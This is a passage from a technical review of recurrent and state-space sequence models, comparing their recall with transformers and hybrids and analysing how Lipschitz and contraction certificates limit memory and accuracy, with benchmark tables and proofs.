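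The results are different for recall. The table gives the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on three tasks. In SWDE and FDA, the model has to extract particular facts from web pages and documents. In the needle test, it has to find one item in a text of 4,096 tokens, twice the training length. The hybrids have one attention layer for every five recurrent layers.

| Model | SWDE | FDA | Needle, 4,096 tokens |
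|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.9 | 58.4 | 0.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 32.7 | 28.3 | 49.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 11.8 |
| Mamba-3 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 50.6 |
| Mamba-3 MIMO | 36.3 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 54.6 | 58.8 | 60.2 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 58.2 | 71.0 | 0.0 |
| Mamba-3 hybrid | 58.5 | 65.9 | 9.4 |
| Mamba-3 hybrid, extra normalization | 58.6 | 52.4 | 96.0 |

On FDA, the best purely recurrent model found half as many facts as the transformer, although it did better on the general language tests. An average over such tests can therefore hide a large weakness in recall. The weakness also depends on the task, as Lahoti and colleagues call Mamba-3 competitive on two question-answering collections.

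The last column shows no such advantage for attention. The transformer found the needle every time at 2,048 tokens and never at 4,096. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that its position encoding may be the cause, so the transformer probably failed because the length was unfamiliar, not because of a limit of attention itself. All these models are small by current standards and 4,096 tokens is a short text, so the comparison gives little evidence about recall over hundreds of thousands of tokens, where a fixed state is at the greatest disadvantage.

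### Hybrids

Adding a few attention layers to a linear recurrent model is enough to restore recall. All four hybrids in the table beat the transformer on SWDE, and three of them beat it on FDA. Arora and colleagues found in 2023 that attention restricted to selected positions could close 97.4% of the gap between a convolutional model and a transformer. The counting argument does not apply to a hybrid because its attention layers keep a record of every token. If one layer in six uses attention, that record takes up about a sixth of the memory it would in a transformer with similar layers, but it still grows with the length of the text.

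The savings matter most for long outputs. In Lahoti and colleagues' speed tests, an optimized transformer with about a billion parameters took seven times as long as Mamba-3 to process and generate sequences of 16,384 tokens. At 512 tokens, the two were about equally fast.

Lahoti and colleagues expect linear recurrent layers to appear mostly in hybrids. They cite large hybrid models that use layers such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, published in 2025 by the Kimi team, NVIDIA, Tencent's Hunyuan team and others. They say these models match pure transformers and are much more efficient.

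A single ordinary attention layer prevents a model from being certified, even if all the other layers are bounded, because ordinary attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. The designer could use L2 attention or limit the weights, as Newhouse and colleagues did. But in the hybrids that Lahoti and colleagues cite, the recurrent layers also compute their coefficients from the input, so bounding the attention layers alone would not certify these models.

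### Where fixed coefficients are enough

Many tasks don't require a model to look up an arbitrary detail from the distant past. A controller, for instance, mostly needs the current state of the plant, which may consist of a few dozen numbers. For a linear plant with Gaussian noise, engineers have long used the Kalman filter, which condenses all past measurements into an estimate with as many components as the plant's state. If the plant and the noise don't change over time, the filter's coefficients converge to fixed values and the filter becomes a linear core.

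Sensor recordings also suit such cores. Samples arrive at regular intervals, and the useful information often lies in slow trends and oscillations, which fixed filters extract well. Rusch and Rus (2025), in *Oscillatory State-Space Models*, built a time-invariant model called LinOSS for data of this kind. Its core is a set of oscillators driven by the input $u$,

$$y'' = -Ay + Bu,$$

where $A$ is diagonal with no negative entries. They convert the equation to steps in two ways. In one version the oscillations fade, and in the other they keep their energy.

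Rusch and Rus tested LinOSS on six classification tasks, with sequences of 405 to 17,984 steps, and on estimating heart rate from wrist sensors over 49,920 steps. The table compares the fading version with other models. S6 is Mamba's selective layer without the rest of the Mamba block.

| Model | Coefficients | Average accuracy, six tasks | Heart rate: mean squared error (hundredths) |
|---|---|---|---|
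| LinOSS | fixed | 67.8% | 6.4 |
| LRU | fixed | 61.7% | 12.2 |
| S5 | fixed | 61.8% | 12.6 |
| S6 | selective | 62.0% | 12.9 |
| Mamba | selective | 58.6% | 10.7 |

Selective coefficients did not consistently help here. Mamba was better than the LRU at estimating heart rate but worse on average at classification, and LinOSS beat both in each column. The classification results varied a lot around these averages, however. On one task, the standard deviation of Mamba's accuracy between runs was 16 percentage points, and on another the LRU beat LinOSS.

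Neither comparison includes a transformer. Rusch and Rus did compare LinOSS with three transformer variants on forecasting the weather 720 hours ahead. The two versions of LinOSS had mean absolute errors of 0.51 and 0.53, while the best transformer had 0.73. But these transformers date from 2019 to 2021, so the result doesn't show that LinOSS would beat a current one.

LinOSS has a linear core but no certificate. Rusch and Rus prove that no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value and conclude that the state can't blow up, which is true if the absolute values stay below 1. In the energy-conserving version, they all equal exactly 1, so an input that keeps driving an oscillator at its own frequency makes its swings grow without limit, and the gain is infinite.

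The fading version has a similar problem when an entry of $A$ is zero, which can happen in training because LinOSS replaces negative entries with zero. The equation then becomes $y''=Bu$, which adds up the input twice, although Rusch and Rus describe this case as switching a dimension off. With $B=1$, a time step of 1 and a constant input of 1, $y$ reaches about 1.2 billion after 49,920 steps. If the entry $a$ is positive, the oscillator's gain is finite but at least $|B|/a$, because a constant input drives it towards $B/a$ times the input.

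To certify a LinOSS model, a designer would have to keep all entries of $A$ above a positive minimum, limit $B$ and the output weights, and replace the gated linear units between its layers.

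## What ability does the guarantee itself cost?

Most of the weaknesses in the previous section also affect uncertified models. A model with a fixed-size state can't copy arbitrarily long texts whether or not its gain is bounded, and fixed coefficients make selective copying just as hard for an uncertified S4. The guarantee accounts only for the ability that the same model loses when its designer adds a bound. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because certain tasks need more amplification than the bound allows. The rest occurs because the construction excludes more models than the bound requires, or because training doesn't find the best model within the bound.

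### One token that changes every later output

Let two input sequences of length $T$ differ only in their first token, by an amount $\delta$. Suppose the task requires every output to change by at least as much as that token did. Then

$$\|\Delta y\| = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\Delta y(t)|^2} \ \ge\ \sqrt{T}\,|\delta|,$$

so any valid Lipschitz bound is at least $\sqrt T$. For 10,000 steps that means at least 100, and no finite bound covers all lengths. The argument assumes nothing about the inside of the model, so more layers or a nonlinear recurrence won't help.

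Running parity is a task of this kind, since flipping the first bit flips the answer at every step. So is a permanent memory switch, which outputs 0 until a certain signal arrives and 1 from then on. Neither task has even a finite L2 gain, the weaker guarantee. An input of a single 1 followed by zeros has energy norm 1, but the correct output is 1 at every step, which has infinite energy.

How close a model can get to $\sqrt T$ depends on the design of its switch. A linear core with eigenvalue 1 adds up its inputs, so one pulse raises the output permanently. But a long constant input makes the sum keep growing, and over 10,000 steps the gain of this core is about 6,400. A running maximum, $x(t+1)=\max(x(t),u(t))$, also stays raised after a pulse. Changing the input sequence changes its output at any step by at most the largest change made to the input, so over 10,000 steps its Lipschitz constant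 is exactly 100. The recurrence has to be nonlinear to achieve this.

A model with a tighter bound can still give the right answers at a fixed length, because a program can read a decision from very small numbers. If the model outputs parity as a single number, $+m$ for odd and $-m$ for even, flipping the first bit changes that number by $2m$ at all $T$ steps, so a bound $L$ requires $m \le L/(2\sqrt T)$. The certified radius, $m/L$, is then at most 0.005 for 10,000 steps, although a radius of 0.5 would be possible in principle because the two values of a bit are 1 apart. Here the bound mostly reduces the margin, and with it the robustness that the certificate was supposed to prove.

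### A delay needs states instead of gain

A model with a small gain need not forget. A pure delay of $k$ steps, like the ten-step chain of states described earlier, has gain 1 even for $k = 10{,}000$. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021), the original paper on RENs, lists the general form of this chain as a special case of RENs, with one block of state for each step of delay.

Here each token affects only one output, unlike in the switch. If a token has to change $m$ later outputs by its own size, the gain must be at least $\sqrt m$, however far away those outputs are. A model can recall a phone number once with a small gain. But if it has to repeat the number on every request, a certificate for all inputs must also cover text with a request at every step, so the gain must again grow as $\sqrt T$.

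A linear core needs at least $k$ states to reproduce a delay of $k$ steps. Suppose it has fewer. A series of $k$ inputs contains $k$ free numbers, and requiring them to leave the state at zero imposes fewer than $k$ linear conditions, so some nonzero series does leave the state at zero. The delay must return this series over the next $k$ steps, while the core returns only zeros. In the worst case, then, a core with even one state too few does no better than a model that always outputs zero.

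With a single state, the guarantee removes almost all long-range memory. A one-state core with eigenvalue $\lambda$ and gain at most 1 must have $|cb| \le 1-\lambda^2$, as shown earlier, so it returns at most $\lambda^{j-1}(1-\lambda^2)$ of an input $j$ steps later. The best choice of $\lambda$ makes this about $0.74/j$, or 0.00007 after 10,000 steps.

A gain bound prevents a model from saving states by packing many tokens into one number, as in the earlier example with digits. Reading a digit stored $k$ decimal places down requires a slope of about $10^k$, and the same slope magnifies small changes in recent tokens. Because the bound limits this slope, a certified model needs more states to recall more tokens exactly.

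Noise is another difficulty, because in a delay of gain 1, errors travel with the signal and accumulate at each step. *Nearly extensive sequential memory lifetime achieved by coupled nonlinear neurons* (2012) analyses chains of noisy neurons that avoid this. If the slope of each layer's average response at zero activity is above 1, the layer has two stable levels of activity and pushes the signal back towards the nearer one. A chain of $N$ neurons can then hold a memory for about $N/\log N$ steps. A network with Lipschitz bound 1 cannot remove noise this way, because a layer that does so also amplifies differences around the midpoint. Ten layers of slope 2, for example, would turn a difference of 0.001 into about 1 before saturation stopped the growth.

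Memories that fade gradually need far fewer states. Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, studies forecasts in which the value from $j$ steps ago has weight $cj^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$. These weights fall far more slowly than an exponential, but their sum is finite, so the gain is also finite. Song proves that the error of the best linear model with $r$ states shrinks like $e^{-\sqrt r}$, up to constants in front and in the exponent. The number of states needed to reach an error of $\tau$ therefore grows with the square of $\log(1/\tau)$. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about four times as many states.

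### What contraction rules out

Contraction limits how long a model's state can retain information, whatever the size of the outputs. If two texts differ only at the start, a model with contraction rate 0.999 and overshoot 1 reaches two different states and then reads the same tokens from both. After 10,000 steps, the difference between the states has shrunk to $0.999^{10000} \approx 0.000045$ of its original size, whether it encoded a name, a parity bit or the position of a switch.

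*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) expresses this loss in bits. If each step multiplies differences by at most $L$, a state component stored with $b$ bits has at most $b + T\log_2 L$ usable bits after $T$ steps. The example loses 14.4 bits, which leaves 1.6 of 16 bits or 17.6 of 32. The proof assumes that the smallest visible difference is always $2^{-b}$. Floating-point numbers resolve much smaller differences near zero, so a state that fades towards zero may keep more information than this bound.

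A contraction certificate with a large overshoot allows long and exact memories. For example, a delay of 10,000 steps is contracting because any difference in its state eventually leaves the chain. Until then, the difference can keep its full size, so with rate 0.999 the overshoot has to be about 22,000. No contraction certificate allows a permanent memory, whatever its rate and overshoot, because the two positions of a switch would have to stay apart forever under the same input.

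Song turns the case without overshoot into a limit on forecasting. If every step shrinks state differences by a factor $\rho<1$, the influence of an input $j$ steps back is at most a constant times $\rho^{\,j-1}$. The target's weights $cj^{-\alpha}$ fall more slowly, so beyond some age the model must underestimate them. With $\delta = -\log\rho$, this happens after roughly $\frac1\delta\log\frac1\delta$ steps, and the squared weights from there on add up to an error that training can't remove. Working backwards from a desired error $\tau$ gives

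$$\delta \ \lesssim\ \tau^{1/(2\alpha-1)}\,\log(e/\tau).$$

For $\alpha = 1.5$, lowering the error a hundredfold requires a contraction margin about ten times smaller, ignoring the logarithm, such as moving from a rate of 0.99 to about 0.999. Song stresses that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the experiments, contracting models fitted an exponential memory almost perfectly when its decay matched their own rate, so the error comes from the mismatch between the memory's decay and the model's.

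Forgetting can also be useful. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) considers linear networks of $N$ neurons that store an endless stream of symbols and multiply their state by $\lambda$ at each step. With $\lambda = 1$, old symbols accumulate until no symbol can be recovered. With $\lambda<1$, the sensitivity to a symbol $K$ steps back is $\lambda^K\sqrt{N(1-\lambda^2)}$, which for $K = 100$ is highest at $\lambda \approx 0.995$. Requiring a contraction rate near this value therefore doesn't reduce such a network's ability to recall symbols from 100 steps back.

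### Ways around the limit, and their price

The $\sqrt T$ argument counts every output equally over an unlimited time. A designer can change either assumption.

The simplest change is to fix a maximum length. For texts of up to 10,000 tokens, a bound of 100 is loose enough to allow the running maximum. A length limit is acceptable for a document classifier, but a controller that runs for months would exceed it and lose the guarantee. A bound of 100 also gives a certified radius of only 0.02 with the margin of 2.8 from the first example.

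If only the final output matters, the factor $\sqrt T$ disappears. The final parity of a bit string changes by at most 1 when the string changes by at least 1, so a bound of 1 is enough at any length. Averaging the outputs over time has a similar effect, because the average changes by at most $\|\Delta y\|/\sqrt T$. A sequence bound of 100 over 10,000 steps then becomes a bound of 1.

For a linear mode, the bound on the final state is much tighter than the bound on the whole output sequence. The mode with eigenvalue 0.999 has a gain of 1,000, but an input change of energy norm 1 can move its final state by at most $1/\sqrt{1-\lambda^2} \approx 22.4$. The LRU's normalization divides by this number, so it bounds each mode's final state as long as the normalization stays in force. In a deep model, the tighter bound helps only in the last layer, because every earlier layer passes on its whole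 output sequence. It doesn't help in a feedback loop, because the plant reacts to every output.

Another option is to give later outputs less weight. If the output at step $t$ counts $0.999^t$ times its size, the running maximum has a bound of 22.4 for all lengths. By step 10,000, however, an output counts about 1/22,000 of its size, so the bound would permit enormous errors there. (The weightings in LipSSM apply to channels and are the same at every step, so they don't affect the $\sqrt T$ argument.)

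Weights can also depend on frequency. Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues (2026), in *BoBDeLaN*, built a controller for a robot arm that picks up objects of unknown weight. A REN reads the recent joint positions, speeds and unexplained torques and summarizes them in a vector $z$, which adjusts a physical model of the arm. In front of the REN sits a low-pass filter $W$. For two histories $h$ and $h'$, scaled by the typical size of each measurement, and with identical initial states, the guarantee is

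$$\|\Delta z\|_T \le \gamma\,\|W\Delta h\|_T \quad\text{for every } T.$$

The filter averages recent measurements twice, with a smoothing constant between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a disturbance that changes sign at every step passes at 0.3% of its size, while a steady one passes in full. An engineer can therefore permit a larger $\gamma$ for slow changes, such as a new payload, without letting sensor noise through. However, the filter delays the response to sudden changes. It also does not allow a switch, because the bound uses the same $\gamma$ for every $T$.

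### Accuracy as the bound tightens

The clearest measurements come from *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, which trained the same kind of model under several prescribed bounds. The models, each with about 118,000 parameters, predicted the accelerations at three points of an F-16 fighter jet while a device shook one wing. In the table, sensitivity is the largest ratio of output change to input change that a gradient search found, and error is relative to the size of the measured signal.

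| Prescribed Lipschitz bound | Sensitivity found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none (contraction only) | 91.0 | 16.2% |

A loose bound raises the error only slightly here, while a tight one nearly doubles it. With bounds of 10 and 20, the models used almost all the sensitivity they were allowed, so the bound itself was limiting them. Some of this error is unavoidable, since no model with a small gain can reproduce a structure that resonates strongly. The error with a bound of 100 is harder to explain, because the search found a sensitivity of only 91 in the model without a bound, and the model with a bound of 100 reached just 60.6. Its extra percentage point of error may therefore come from training or from the way the weights are constructed, rather than from a need for more gain.

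Under an adversarial perturbation with energy norm below 0.05, an unconstrained recurrent network amplified the change 980-fold and an unconstrained LSTM amplified it 290-fold. Two bounded RENs amplified it 37-fold and 8.6-fold. RENs with loose bounds were more robust than the LSTM and also slightly more accurate.

The same experiments show how easy it is to blame a guarantee for errors caused by a weak architecture. An earlier robust recurrent network without the REN's implicit layer had an error of 24%, compared with 16% for the REN, although both guaranteed only contraction. Adding a Lipschitz bound of about 20 to the REN raised its error by the same amount. *LipKernel* reports a similar result for image classifiers. With bounds of 1 and 2, its construction was more accurate on clean images and more robust than two other ways of enforcing a Lipschitz bound.

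Networks without recurrence show the same general trade-off. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) varied the bound on classifiers of handwritten digits and found that lowering the Lipschitz constant came with higher test error. One of the other models compared was extremely sensitive to some inputs but no more accurate, so greater sensitivity does not always improve accuracy. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024), policies with small bounds were much more robust to disturbances, random noise and targeted attacks. Less conservative constructions also gave finer control over how much performance to give up for robustness.

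In some cases the model with the guarantee did better. Schulze and colleagues report that their REN predicted the unexplained torques more accurately than an LSTM behind the same filter, and lost less accuracy when they injected disturbances. The two models also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't show that the guarantee caused the gain. *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models* (2020) reports that enforcing contraction improved the accuracy of recurrent networks that trace contours in images. Contraction suits this task because the image is still, so the network can converge on an answer and has no early token to remember.

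How much performance a model loses under a bound also depends on where training starts. Massai and colleagues generated linear systems with gain 3 whose responses took between about 10 and 200 steps to fade, and trained both L2RU cores on them under a bound of 3. On the systems with long memory, the square core did badly from a random start and much better when its eigenvalues started near the unit circle. The diagonal core was less affected. The bound was the same in both cases, so the poor results after a random start were a failure of training. However, the training sequences had only 64 steps, so they covered only the beginning of the slowest responses.

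No one has yet published the corresponding comparison, of the same SSM trained with and without a prescribed bound, for language or for long-sequence benchmarks such as Path-X. The tests described earlier don't fill this gap. The full L2RU model had a trainable bound, and the image classifiers of Barbara and colleagues were only contracting. The LipSSM test used a fixed bound, but the target's memory grew along with the gain it required, so the rise in error can't be attributed to the bound alone. Yoshino and colleagues leave larger sequence tasks for future work. The nearest result for text is the transformer of Newhouse and colleagues, which lost almost half of the baseline's accuracy with a bound of 10, but an unknown part of that loss came from their changes to the architecture.

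A test on SSMs would have the same problem, because a certified model also can't use gated linear units or layer normalization. Comparing it with an ordinary SSM would mix the loss of ability caused by the bound with the loss caused by removing those parts. To separate the two, an experimenter would need a third model with the certified architecture but no limit on its gain.
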